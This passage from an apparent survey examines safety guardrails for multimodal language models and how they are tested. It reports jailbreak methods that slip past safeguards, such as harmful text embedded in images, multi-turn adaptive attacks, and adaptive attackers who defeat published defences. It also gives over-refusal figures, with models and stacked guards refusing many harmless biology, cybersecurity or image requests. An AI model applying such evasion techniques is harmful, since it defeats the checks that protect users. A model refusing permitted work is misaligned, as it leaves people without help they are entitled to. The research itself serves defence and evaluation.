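The figures for LLaVA come from *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2025). Liu, Shang and colleagues used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful written requests with harmless images, and ran each request in five versions. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Model | Original image | Blank image | Image with added noise | Caption in place of image | Request alone |
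|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 61.5 | 56.9 | 57.2 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 31.8 | 38.5 | 32.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.1 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 |

Each model had the same weights in every column, so damage from training on images can't explain the difference between columns. The image's content hardly matters either, since a blank image does about as much harm as the original.

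The team then looked at the activation at the last token of each prompt. The activations for prompts with any kind of image formed one group, well apart from those for prompts without an image. Liu and colleagues conclude that refusal training shaped the model's behaviour only in the region of activation space that text prompts occupy, and that an image moves the activations out of that region.

To test this, they moved the activations back with a method called CMRM:

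$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}})$$

Here *h* is the activation for the request with its image, $h_{\text{text}}$ the activation for the request alone, and $h_{\text{blank}}$ the activation for the request with a meaningless image. If these are (6, 3), (1, 4) and (5, 4), and α is 1, the correction is (−4, 0), which gives (2, 3). This removes the effect of having an image at all but keeps what this particular image adds, which is (1, −1), the difference between (6, 3) and (5, 4) and also between (2, 3) and (1, 4).

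Applying this correction in every layer lowered the smaller LLaVA's rate of unsafe answers from 61.5 to 3.2 percent. Its accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 68.0 to 66.1 percent. Using a single correction for all requests, which avoids the extra runs needed to calculate one for each request, lowered the unsafe rate to 5.4 percent.

The intervention is good evidence that the shift in activations causes much of the problem. But the team treated safe answers and refusals as the same and didn't count refusals of harmless requests with images, so the method's full side effects are unknown. All three models are also old. In later tests that delivered harmful requests through the image, attacks succeeded 43 percent of the time on LLaVA-1.5, 35 percent on Qwen2.5-VL and 13 percent on the newer Qwen3-VL.

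### Where the harm is

The harm in a request can be in the image, as when someone asks for a caption to a photograph of a killing, or in the text, as when someone asks how to build a weapon and attaches a photograph of a garden. It can also arise only from the combination. The question "How do I get a copy of this?" and a photograph of a passport are each harmless alone, but together they may be a request for help with forgery if the passport belongs to someone else. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, call such cases fused safety risks.

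A text filter can catch the request about the weapon but not the other two. An image filter might catch the photograph of the killing. Only a guardrail that checks the text and image together could catch the passport example.

Test sets often obscure these differences. In VLSafe, the text alone reveals the harm. The last column of the table shows that the models handled 96 to 99 percent of its requests safely without any image. A filter that ignored the images could therefore score very well on VLSafe and still miss every case like the passport. The title of VLSBench, a 2025 set of 2,241 harmful requests with images, calls this problem "visual leakage". Rerunning a test without its images is an easy way to check for it. If a guardrail's score hardly changes, the test is a poor measure of how well the guardrail understands images.

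CMRM's results on VLSafe have this limitation. Moving activations towards the text-only region should help a model detect harm in the text, but it might not help with harm that depends on the image.

### Checking the image, then guiding the answer

Several defences act only when a request arrives and do not change the model's weights. ECSO, from 2024, has the model check its own answer. If the answer seems unsafe, ECSO replaces the image with a written description and has the model try again, so that the whole request is in text, the form that refusal training covered.

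*ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2025) checks both the image and the answer. When it finds a problem, it starts the answer with a fixed safety phrase, then has the model write several versions of each sentence and keeps the one that scores best for harmlessness and helpfulness. The paper reports an 87.5 percent reduction in unsafe answers to attacks that use both image and text. This matches the fall from 100 to 12.5 percent that Zhu and colleagues list for the larger LLaVA-1.5, the biggest fall among the seven models in their comparison.

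GuardAlign, Zhu and colleagues' own method, tries to fix two weaknesses in this approach. A check on the whole image can miss a small harmful detail in a busy scene. The safety phrase also loses influence as the model processes the request, so an answer may begin with a refusal and then continue with "However" and the harmful content.

For the first problem, GuardAlign divides the image into patches and compares each with written descriptions of unsafe content. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. The cost of matching patch *m* to description *n* is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so a close match is cheap. Optimal transport then finds the cheapest way to match all the patches to all the descriptions:

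$$d = \min_T \sum_{m,n} T_{mn}\,\bigl(1-\cos(x_m, z_n)\bigr)$$

where $T_{mn}$ is the share of the matching that goes to that pair, and every patch and description has a fixed total share.

Suppose there are two patches and two descriptions, each with a share of one half. Matching the first patch costs 0.2 with the first description and 0.6 with the second. Matching the second patch costs 0.7 and 0.9. Pairing each patch with the description of the same number costs 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55, while swapping the descriptions costs 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65, so the method picks the first pairing. If the threshold for a patch's contribution is 0.3, GuardAlign blacks out the first patch, which contributes 0.10, and leaves the second, which contributes 0.45.

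For the second problem, it strengthens the attention from the user's words to the safety phrase in the model's middle layers. On the smaller LLaVA, this step alone cut unsafe answers on the SPA-VL test from 46 to 32 percent, and adding the blacked-out patches lowered the rate to 10 percent.

The table compares the two methods by the percentage of unsafe answers on some of the same models. FigStep places the harmful request in the image.

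| Model | Test | No defence | ETA | GuardAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | SPA-VL | 46.0 | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | FigStep | 58.6 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | SPA-VL | 15.9 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | FigStep | 45.2 | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | SPA-VL | 7.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | FigStep | 41.6 | 8.2 | 3.5 |

GuardAlign's advertised reduction of "up to 39%" on SPA-VL is relative to ETA, since GuardAlign's 10.3 is 39 percent less than ETA's 17.0. The difference in speed is larger. The SPA-VL test took 37 minutes without a defence, 42 minutes with GuardAlign and two and a half hours with ETA.

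LLaVA's accuracy on ordinary questions about images rose slightly with GuardAlign, from 78.5 to 79.2 percent, but these questions rarely concern anything that looks harmful. If a nurse asked about a photograph of a wound, GuardAlign might black out the wound, and the tests don't measure how often this would happen.

### Changing the choice of tokens

*Immune* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies value-guided decoding to models that take images as input. It uses a reward model that scores safety to reweight the candidates for each token.

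The paper claims that Immune reduces the success rate of text-based jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.6 by 57.82 percent. This could mean percentage points or a proportion. If the rate started at 60 percent, the first would leave about 2 percent and the second about 25 percent. A later test in *SafeNexus* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found smaller reductions. On requests with images, Immune lowered attack success from 51 to 31 percent on Qwen2.5-Omni, from 46 to 38 percent on VITA-1.5 and from 59 to 45 percent on MiniCPM-o. However, Yu and colleagues used different models and were testing Immune as a rival to their own method.

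*SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) changes how a model chooses tokens, unlike Ghosh and colleagues' steering method of the same name. It uses a small probe trained on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts with images. For each of the first few tokens of an answer, the program shortlists the most likely candidates and calculates the activation that each would lead to. The probe scores these activations, and the program picks a token by its score rather than its original probability.

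The program favours tokens that score as more harmful. This is because the probe learned to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a model that is starting to refuse carries a stronger signal of harm than one that is starting to comply. If "Sorry" scores 2 and "Sure" scores −1, softmax gives "Sorry" a probability of 95 percent. On a harmless question, "Sorry" should rarely make the shortlist. But if the shortlist for a harmful question contains no refusing word, the program can't choose a refusal.

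The probe's signal was weaker when the harm was in the image than when it was in the text. SafeSteer therefore also adds a vector meant to move harmful requests with images towards where their text versions lie. (As printed, the paper's formula for this has the wrong sign, and so does one of the formulas for CMRM.)

On the FigStep test, SafeSteer cut attack success from 35.2 to 1.8 percent on Qwen2.5-VL, from 12.6 to 0.6 percent on Qwen3-VL and from 42.8 to 23.4 percent on LLaVA-1.5. The paper's headline figure of 33.4 percent is the drop on Qwen2.5-VL in percentage points. This is the largest of the three drops, although the paper also calls it an average. On another test, ECSO protected LLaVA better than SafeSteer did.

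SafeSteer slows Qwen2.5-VL only slightly, from 98 tokens per second to 93, while ECSO slows it to 29. SafeSteer's effect on usefulness is less clear. On MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images, Qwen2.5-VL's score fell from 57.5 to 52.2, while Qwen3-VL's rose from 46.6 to 56.0. The harmless prompts used to train the probe also came from MM-Vet, so SafeSteer may interfere more with harmless questions from other sources.

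### A refusal direction borrowed from text

Harmful images are harder to collect than harmful text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, June 2026) tested whether developers could do without harmful images by using the refusal direction that a model learned from text. Steering along this direction made models refuse more harmful images, but it also made them refuse harmless ones. When steered at one layer, Google's Gemma 3 refused 96 percent of harmless images.

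This happened because activations for both harmless and harmful images pointed strongly along the refusal direction. In Gemma 3, an image moves activations partly towards refusal, so the shift that Liu and colleagues found is not simply a shift away from refusal. Even so, the model describes nearly all the images when it is not steered.

The team's method, MARS, first removes this common effect. It runs the model on images of random colours, which show nothing harmful or harmless, and takes the average activation μ. For each new request it subtracts μ from the activation *h* and checks whether the result points towards refusal. Apart from a tiny constant, the method comes to

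$$h' = \begin{cases} h + r\,\hat d & \text{if } (h-\mu)\cdot \hat d > 0 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat d$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The length of the push, *r*, is the distance from *h* − μ to the nearer of two points, the average for text requests that the model refused and the average for those it answered.

Suppose $\hat d$ is (1, 0), μ is (4, 1), and the averages are (3, 0) for refused requests and (−3, 0) for answered ones. A harmful image has the activation (6, 1). Subtracting μ leaves (2, 0), which is positive along $\hat d$ and 1 away from the refused average. MARS pushes the activation by 1 to (7, 1), and the model refuses. A harmless image has the activation (3, 1). Subtracting μ leaves (−1, 0), which is negative along $\hat d$, so MARS does nothing. Without the subtraction, the harmless image's activation would also be positive along $\hat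 d$, and MARS would push it towards refusal.

A drawback of the formula is that it can push a borderline activation harder than a clearly harmful one. An activation of (0.1, 0) after the subtraction is barely on the positive side, but it is 2.9 away from the refused average, so it gets a bigger push than the clearly harmful image did. Because the gate is either on or off, a small error near zero can turn an ordinary answer into a refusal.

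The table gives results before and after MARS, in percent. The image columns show refusals of requests for captions. The video column shows refusals of harmful requests that pair an unsafe video with a harmless question. MMMU tests knowledge and reasoning with images.

| Model | Harmful images refused | Harmless images refused | Harmful video requests refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
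| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | not tested | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 28.8 → 69.2 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 4.7 → 11.9 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 28.8 → 88.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 26.2 → 78.2 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

AdaSteer, designed for text, raised refusals of harmful images by less than five points on every model. Subtracting μ was essential to MARS on some models. Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused 99 percent of harmless images.

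Qwen3.5 lost 12.6 points on MMMU, which would rule the method out for most purposes, although the paper describes the result as modest over-refusal. The same model refused only 0.6 percent of one set of harmless images, so testing over-refusal on a single set can be misleading.

Refusing to caption a harmful image isn't always right. A blind person who asks what a violent news photograph shows has a good reason to want an answer, but the test counts any refusal to caption such an image as a success.

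### Comparing what the text and image predict

FlowGuard, which Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, introduced, is aimed at harm that arises from the combination. It runs the model three times before answering, once with the text alone, once with the image and a neutral request such as "Describe this image", and once with both. Each run gives a set of probabilities for the first token of an answer, which FlowGuard compares in four ways. Two of its measures are how far the image changes the prediction from the text, and how much the combination reduces uncertainty:

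$$U = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{both}} \,\|\, P_{\text{text}}), \qquad S = \frac{H(P_{\text{text}}) + H(P_{\text{image}})}{2} - H(P_{\text{both}})$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and the entropy *H* measures how spread out a set is. An ordinary image helps clarify what the text means. If the entropies are 2 for the text alone, 3 for the image alone and 1 for both together, *S* is 1.5. If an attack makes the model more uncertain with both than with either alone, raising the entropy for both to 3.2, *S* is −0.7. The other two measures are the change from the image-only prediction and the agreement between the text-only and image-only predictions.

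An algorithm learns the usual range of these four numbers from 10,000 ordinary questions about photographs and flags requests that fall outside it. FlowGuard needs no examples of attacks. It uses only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, not the model's activations, so it can work with a closed model if the provider reveals those probabilities.

Three attacks using both text and image succeeded 90 percent of the time on average against LLaVA-1.5 on VLSU, a test set chosen for harm that comes from combining the two. The average fell to 24 percent with Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard model for text and images, and to 9 percent with FlowGuard. On another test set, Llama Guard 4 did better against attacks through the text alone, which succeeded 7 percent of the time on average, compared with 12 percent for FlowGuard. The two guards should therefore work well together.

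FlowGuard flagged 2.4 percent of harmless requests, which is low for a research method but high for real traffic. It also detects unusual requests, which aren't the same as harmful ones, so a service whose users often send X-rays or engineering drawings would need to train it on those.

### Guard models for images

A guard model for images may have to judge the image itself, the request that comes with it, or the model's answer. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 1.5 million examples that covers all three. Each example has one of five labels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe.

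For requests and answers, the labels come from three existing guards. When all three agree, the example goes at one end of the scale, and when they disagree, it goes in between. One of the three, Qwen3Guard, processes only text. If it judges the question about the passport without the image, it will probably label it safe, so that request is unlikely to be labelled "clearly unsafe" even if both of the other guards flag it. The labels may therefore understate the risk in the cases that most need a guard for images.

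The team trained guards of two, four and eight billion parameters on this data. Besides a label, each guard gives a risk score from 0 to 100, calculated from the probability $p_\ell$ of each level:

$$s = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{5} \ell\,p_\ell - 1}{4}$$

If the probabilities from safest to least safe are 10, 10, 20, 40 and 20 percent, the average level is 3.5 and the score is 62.5.

The table gives average F1 scores, out of 100, on other groups' test sets. The first average covers five tests of images and requests, and the second covers two tests of answers.

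| Guard | Parameters (billions) | Images and requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAtlas Guard | 8 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| SafeAtlas Guard | 2 | 79.7 | 77.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 3 | 78.3 | 69.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 | 68.2 | 73.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 42.3 | 51.9 |

As with text guards, size makes little difference. Part of SafeAtlas Guard's lead may come from its thresholds, which the team set separately for each test, using validation data where available. Images by themselves were the hardest to judge. On the team's own test set, the largest version scored 95 for requests and 93 for answers but only 74 for images.

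People also disagree with the labels fairly often. When five annotators rated 600 examples, their most common choice matched the original five-level label 52.5 percent of the time and the guard's prediction 59.8 percent of the time. Most mismatches were by one level. Small differences in score mean little, but when two examples' scores were at least 50 apart, people agreed with the ranking 97 percent of the time.

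A separate guard has to process the image again. *PGuard* (2026), which Alibaba's AAIG team presented in November, avoids this by using a probe to read the main model's activations. The same probe can cover images and text because the language model handles image vectors and words in one sequence. PGuard combines activations from several layers, with weights that vary from token to token, because the clearest sign of harm may appear in different layers. It scores the prompt before the answer begins and can then score every token of the answer.

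PGuard added between 0.8 and 2.3 percent to the total time when run on a model with 122 billion parameters. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B as the main model, PGuard's average F1 on requests with images was 74, compared with 64 for HiddenDetect, an earlier method that reads activations, and 47 for Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 also performed poorly on images in the SafeAtlas tests, so PGuard's lead over it is not very impressive. On text requests, PGuard averaged 84, close to the best separate guards. It can also serve as a first stage that passes suspicious cases to a slower guard.

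Memes are harder still because their meaning can depend on context outside the image and text. A picture of a rubbish lorry captioned "Your taxi is here" is a mild joke between friends, but abuse when someone posts it in reply to a refugee family. MemeSense, a 2025 method, tries to supply some of the missing context by giving a model related memes as examples, along with social common sense. This can help with irony and symbols that many people would recognise, but it doesn't provide information about who posted the meme or to whom. A guard that receives only the meme must therefore still treat the joke and the abuse alike.

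### Audio and video

Much of the research concerns images, according to Li and colleagues' survey of models that combine several kinds of input. Methods for images don't always work for sound or video. Zhu and colleagues say that GuardAlign would need new ways to represent these inputs before it could check them.

Yu and colleagues' SafeNexus is one of the few methods tested on text, images, audio and video. It identifies individual neurons, here meaning single positions in the hidden layer of a feed-forward network. A neuron's importance is its average activation multiplied by the size of its effect on the network's output. In each layer, the team took the 3 percent of neurons that were most important on harmful requests and excluded any that were also in the top 3 percent on harmless ones. They did this separately for text, images and audio, then kept the neurons that appeared in all three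 lists.

Switching off these shared neurons raised the average attack success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni from 29 to 45 percent, while switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 30 percent. The shared neurons therefore contribute to refusals, whatever the form of the request.

SafeNexus can strengthen them by tripling their activations while the model runs, or by retraining only the weights that feed them, which make up less than 0.05 percent of all weights. The table shows attack success rates in percent with no defence, with tripled activations, and with retraining, in that order.

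| Model | Text | Text and image | Text and audio | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.8 → 0.4 → 0.2 | 51.2 → 12.2 → 11.2 | 23.2 → 8.0 → 3.4 | 40.0 → 12.6 → 3.6 |
| VITA-1.5 | 10.0 → 1.4 → 0.6 | 46.0 → 17.0 → 3.6 | 22.0 → 3.2 → 0.8 | 32.6 → 5.4 → 1.2 |
| MiniCPM-o | 10.4 → 8.2 → 3.2 | 59.4 → 29.4 → 7.0 | 60.2 → 8.2 → 1.4 | 69.4 → 26.8 → 6.4 |

In the starting figures, audio also weakens refusals, less than images do on two of the models and about as much on MiniCPM-o. These requests came from a different part of the benchmark that the team used to find the neurons. On JALMBench, a separate set of audio jailbreaks, tripling the activations cut attack success from 40 to 10 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 64 to 10 percent for VITA-1.5.

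SARSteer, an earlier steering method for audio, was less dependable than SafeNexus in the same tests. It lowered the success rate of attacks with audio from 23 to 8 percent on Qwen2.5-Omni but had almost no effect on VITA-1.5. It also raised Qwen2.5-Omni's refusal rate for harmless prompts from 41 to 59 percent, while SafeNexus left it almost unchanged.

For video, Yu and colleagues reused the neurons they had already found, without any video data. Tripling these neurons' activations lowered attack success on Video-SafetyBench from 31 to 14 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 34 to 23 percent for VITA-1.5. MARS also needed no video data, and it raised refusals on the same benchmark to between 69 and 88 percent for three of the four models tested. For InternVL 3.5, the fourth, refusals rose only from 5 to 12 percent. D'Incà and colleagues point out that refusals grew by a factor of two and a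 half, as they did for the other models, but InternVL 3.5 still failed to refuse nearly nine in ten harmful requests.

Neither study measured over-refusal on harmless videos. Yu and colleagues' over-refusal test used written prompts, and D'Incà and colleagues used still images.

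## How are guardrails tested, and what do they cost?

A test that leaves out harmless requests, as the video tests did, can't show whether a guardrail makes a model less useful. A fair test measures four things on the same system: how much harm the guardrail prevents, how many harmless requests it refuses, how much of its ordinary ability the model keeps, and how much time and computing the guardrail adds. All four are needed because a guardrail can do well on any three by doing badly on the fourth.

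### Two benchmarks and six current models

StrongREJECT, from 2024, tests whether a model gives harmful help. Testers can send its 313 harmful requests as they are or disguise them with jailbreaks. As Mu (2026) describes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, a judge model scores every refusal 0 and rates any other answer on how specific and how convincing it is, and the two ratings are combined into a score from 0 to 1. If they count equally, a convincing answer (0.8) with few usable details (0.2) scores 0.5. Older tests often counted any answer without a refusal as a successful attack, however useless it was.

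OR-Bench tests over-refusal with 80,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful. A model's score is the share it refuses. Researchers often use the hard subset of 1,319 prompts.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran both benchmarks on six models in August 2026, along with XSTest and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Each model got each prompt once, with no jailbreak. An answer counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it was one. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused.

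| Model | StrongREJECT (harmful) | HarmBench (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, model alone | 80.8 | 59.7 | 0.4 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, with Anthropic's filter | 97.1 | 94.3 | 1.6 | 23.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 1.6 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1 | 71.2 | 0.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4 | 94.2 | 2.8 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 91.6 | 0.4 | 19.3 |
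| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9 | 82.2 | 0.4 | 7.0 |

XSTest is now too easy to show differences between these models, but OR-Bench-Hard still shows them. Nearly three quarters of Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard came from Anthropic's filter, so anyone who treats the service as a single model would wrongly attribute those refusals to the model itself. The other companies' filters stopped at most 2 percent of all the prompts in the study, and the table leaves them out.

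GPT-5.6 Sol refused 82.1 percent of the requests, but it didn't necessarily give harmful answers to the rest. OpenAI trains its models to give safe completions, and the judges had a separate label for partial answers that withhold the core of a request. The benchmark's own scoring would account for such answers better than a count of refusals does.

### Ability lost to refusals

Researchers usually check whether a guardrail reduces ordinary ability by testing mathematics or general knowledge, where few questions sound dangerous. The losses can be much larger on other tasks. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models simulate environments in text. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41 percent of its items and Claude Fable 5 refused 80 percent, nearly always because of restrictions on cybersecurity content. Opus 5.5 passed 45 percent of the items it answered, but only about 26 percent of all items. The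 lower figure is a better measure of what a user gets, though the higher one better reflects the model's ability.

The same problem appears in medicine. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 missed 258 questions on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, and three other models all answered 215 of those correctly. On the questions it answered, it was at least as accurate as the others on every benchmark, though those questions may have been easier than the ones it refused.

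Neither a high nor a low refusal rate shows that a model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts about biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless prompts in 92 percent of trials, which would frustrate a biologist. Mistral Large 3 refused in under 1 percent of all trials, including those with borderline prompts, so it seems hardly to distinguish between the prompts. The harmless group had only 12 prompts, each tried five times, so the exact rates are uncertain.

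### How the judge changes the result

People can't read every answer in a large test, so researchers use automatic judges. Simple word matching is unreliable because a model can open with a stock refusal phrase and then answer. GPT-5 mini often did this in Jordan's tests, where word matching put its refusal rate at 32.8 percent and judge models put it at 20.9 percent.

Mu compared six automatic judges with people's labels. On a set of 400 answers, JADES matched these labels 92.3 percent of the time, StrongREJECT's judge 89.5 percent and HarmBench's 88.3 percent. JADES splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. The makers of JADES also built this set, but JADES came first on a second set built by the makers of a rival judge.

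The second set is harder, with 330 answers and no refusals. People judged 73 of these answers to be successful attacks. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, matched the human judgments on 85.5 percent of the answers, but its reported scores imply that it missed 18 of the successes and wrongly counted 30 other answers as successes. Using this judge would therefore give an attack success rate of 26 percent instead of 22.

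Those errors partly cancel, but they wouldn't in a test of a strong guardrail. If *a* is the true attack success rate, *r* the share of real successes that the judge detects, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then

$$\text{measured rate} = r\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

For the JailbreakBench judge, *r* is about 75 percent and *f* about 12 percent. A guardrail that cut the true rate from 50 percent to zero would appear to cut it from 44 percent to 12 percent. The distortion should be smaller for guardrails that produce plain refusals, which are easy to judge, than for those that produce partial help.

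Two capable judges can also disagree. In *MultiBreak* (2026), Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard gave attack success rates that differed by about 30 percent on each of two models. Sometimes a judge gives no verdict. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), the judge declined to assess 240 of 8,003 answers. A second judge classified 167 of these as harmful, so counting all 240 as safe would have made most of the guardrails look several points better than they were.

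### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

A fixed list of test attacks contains ones that worked on some earlier system. A guardrail may block them all because its makers trained it on similar ones. Attackers who adapt to a guardrail look for whatever it misses, and they need only one success. If a guardrail misses one attempt in 1,000, testing it with a list of 100 attacks has a 90 percent chance of revealing no weakness, but someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting through.

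Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, including circuit breakers, against attackers who adapted to each defence. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but against the adaptive attackers most had rates above 90 percent. The study included a contest with more than 500 people, who succeeded in every scenario they faced, while a fixed attack succeeded in none.

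The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On one small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7 percent for fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the adaptive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher.

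Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. Effort also matters in practice. Anthropic's classifiers didn't stop every attacker, but people spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak.

Results also depend on which adaptive attacker is used. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, a guard model let through 3 percent of attacks from one automated attacker and 19 percent from another, even though the second tried about a thirtieth as many prompts.

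### Several guardrails under one protocol

In *SoK*, Wang and colleagues tested nine guardrails on Llama 3 8B, each against the same nine kinds of attack. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives attack success rates in percent for some of the guardrails. It lists the hardest attack, which adapts over several turns of conversation, separately because it dominates the overall average.

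| Guardrail | Average of eight attacks | Adaptive attack over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 91 |
| GuardReasoner, reading prompts | 3.7 | 92 |
| WildGuard, reading prompts | 4.1 | 96 |
| Prompt Guard | 7.0 | 91 |
| Gradient Cuff | 8.6 | 64 |
| Llama Guard, reading answers | 13.3 | 96 |
| SmoothLLM | 23.5 | 85 |

SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the results, made the model less safe on average. None of the defenses tested gave good protection against the multi-turn attack.

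GuardReasoner was the most protective when it checked prompts, but was also among the slowest and used the most memory. Most of the guardrails added no more than half a second of delay. WildGuard wrongly flagged over 10 percent of a sample from OR-Bench when it checked prompts and under 5 percent when it checked answers, but checking answers took longer.

Wang and colleagues also combined five measures into one score, which ranked Prompt Guard first. Prompt Guard itself let through 60 percent of attacks, but the model then refused most of those. Delay and memory made up two fifths of the score, so a service that gave safety more weight would get a different ranking.

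Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences and combinations of them. They chose three combinations for different needs, then checked them on GPT-5.4-mini. "Answer quality" in the table is the relative change in how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's. The delays come from tests with Llama 3 8B.

| Combination | Fall in attack success (%) | Change in answer quality (%) | XSTest refusals (%) | Added delay (seconds) |
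|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompt guards, a safety reminder, three answer guards | 100.0 | +1.4 | 7.6 | 2.16 |
| Two prompt guards, two answer guards | 92.3 | −1.9 | 8.0 | 0.48 |
| Two smaller prompt guards | 90.4 | −6.3 | 1.2 | −0.02 |

The third combination saved a little time because blocked prompts need no answer. It refused few XSTest questions but lowered answer quality the most, while the other two refused more questions but lowered quality less. A test that measured only refusals or only answer quality would have missed one of these drawbacks. Luo and Han did most of their work on older, weaker models because the leading ones stopped nearly every attack in trial runs, which left little for a guardrail to improve.

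*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared six guardrails for models that control physical actions and also found a consistent trade-off between protection, usability and cost.

### Do two guardrails miss the same attacks?

Suppose that two guardrails each miss 10 percent of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If they miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing and 10 percent still get through. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula:

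$$p_{\text{both}} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the misses, and ρ is the correlation between them. If two guardrails each miss 10 percent, both standard deviations are 0.3, and the share that gets past both is 1 percent plus ρ times 9 percent. A correlation of 0.5 would let through 5.5 percent.

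Luo and Han's results allow an estimate of how much the errors of two good guards overlap. As answer filters, Llama Guard reduced attack success by 67.0 percent and WildGuard by 70.8 percent, leaving 33.0 and 29.2 percent. Together they would leave 9.6 percent if their errors were independent and 29.2 percent if their errors overlapped completely. They actually left 16.3 percent, about a third of the way from the first figure to the second, which implies a correlation of about 0.3. At that correlation, the two guards in the example with 10 percent miss rates would let through nearly 4 percent. The estimate is rough because the reductions are averages over several attacks and two models.

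Adding more guards brought smaller gains. With four answer guards, 12.4 percent of attack success remained. If the guards' errors had been independent, less than 3 percent would have remained.

In their own, less encouraging test, Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B and attacked each safeguard separately and the whole stack. The guard model alone cut attack success from 74 to 3 percent. All seven safeguards together cut it to 2 percent, but the one-point difference between the two results is too small to distinguish from chance. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 26 percent with the guard model alone to 83 percent with the full stack. The stack refused 23 of 100 harmless prompts that no single safeguard had caused the model to refuse.

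Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let through 57 percent of attacks, compared with 65 percent for the best of them alone. Testing the six separately and counting only the attacks that got past every one gave an estimate of 47 percent for the combination. Testing each layer by itself therefore made the stack look safer than it was, and it also made the stack look less prone to over-refusal.

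Some harmful requests are easier to get answered and tend to succeed whatever the safeguard, so safeguards that fail on the same requests don't necessarily have the same blind spots. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, about as high as for any pair of safeguards. Accounting for how easily the model answered each request removed 71 percent of the average correlation among the six weaker safeguards.

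Buying guardrails from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier work in which models from different companies gave the same wrong answer in most of the cases that both got wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that more capable models make more correlated errors. A second guardrail is still worth adding if it stops attacks that the first one misses, but a developer has to measure this on the complete system.

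### Access, cost and flexibility

Services also have to consider whether they can install a guardrail and how easily they can change its rules. The table compares the main families of methods. The last column gives the largest models in the tests and products covered so far.

| Method | Access needed | Added cost per request | Changing the policy | Largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
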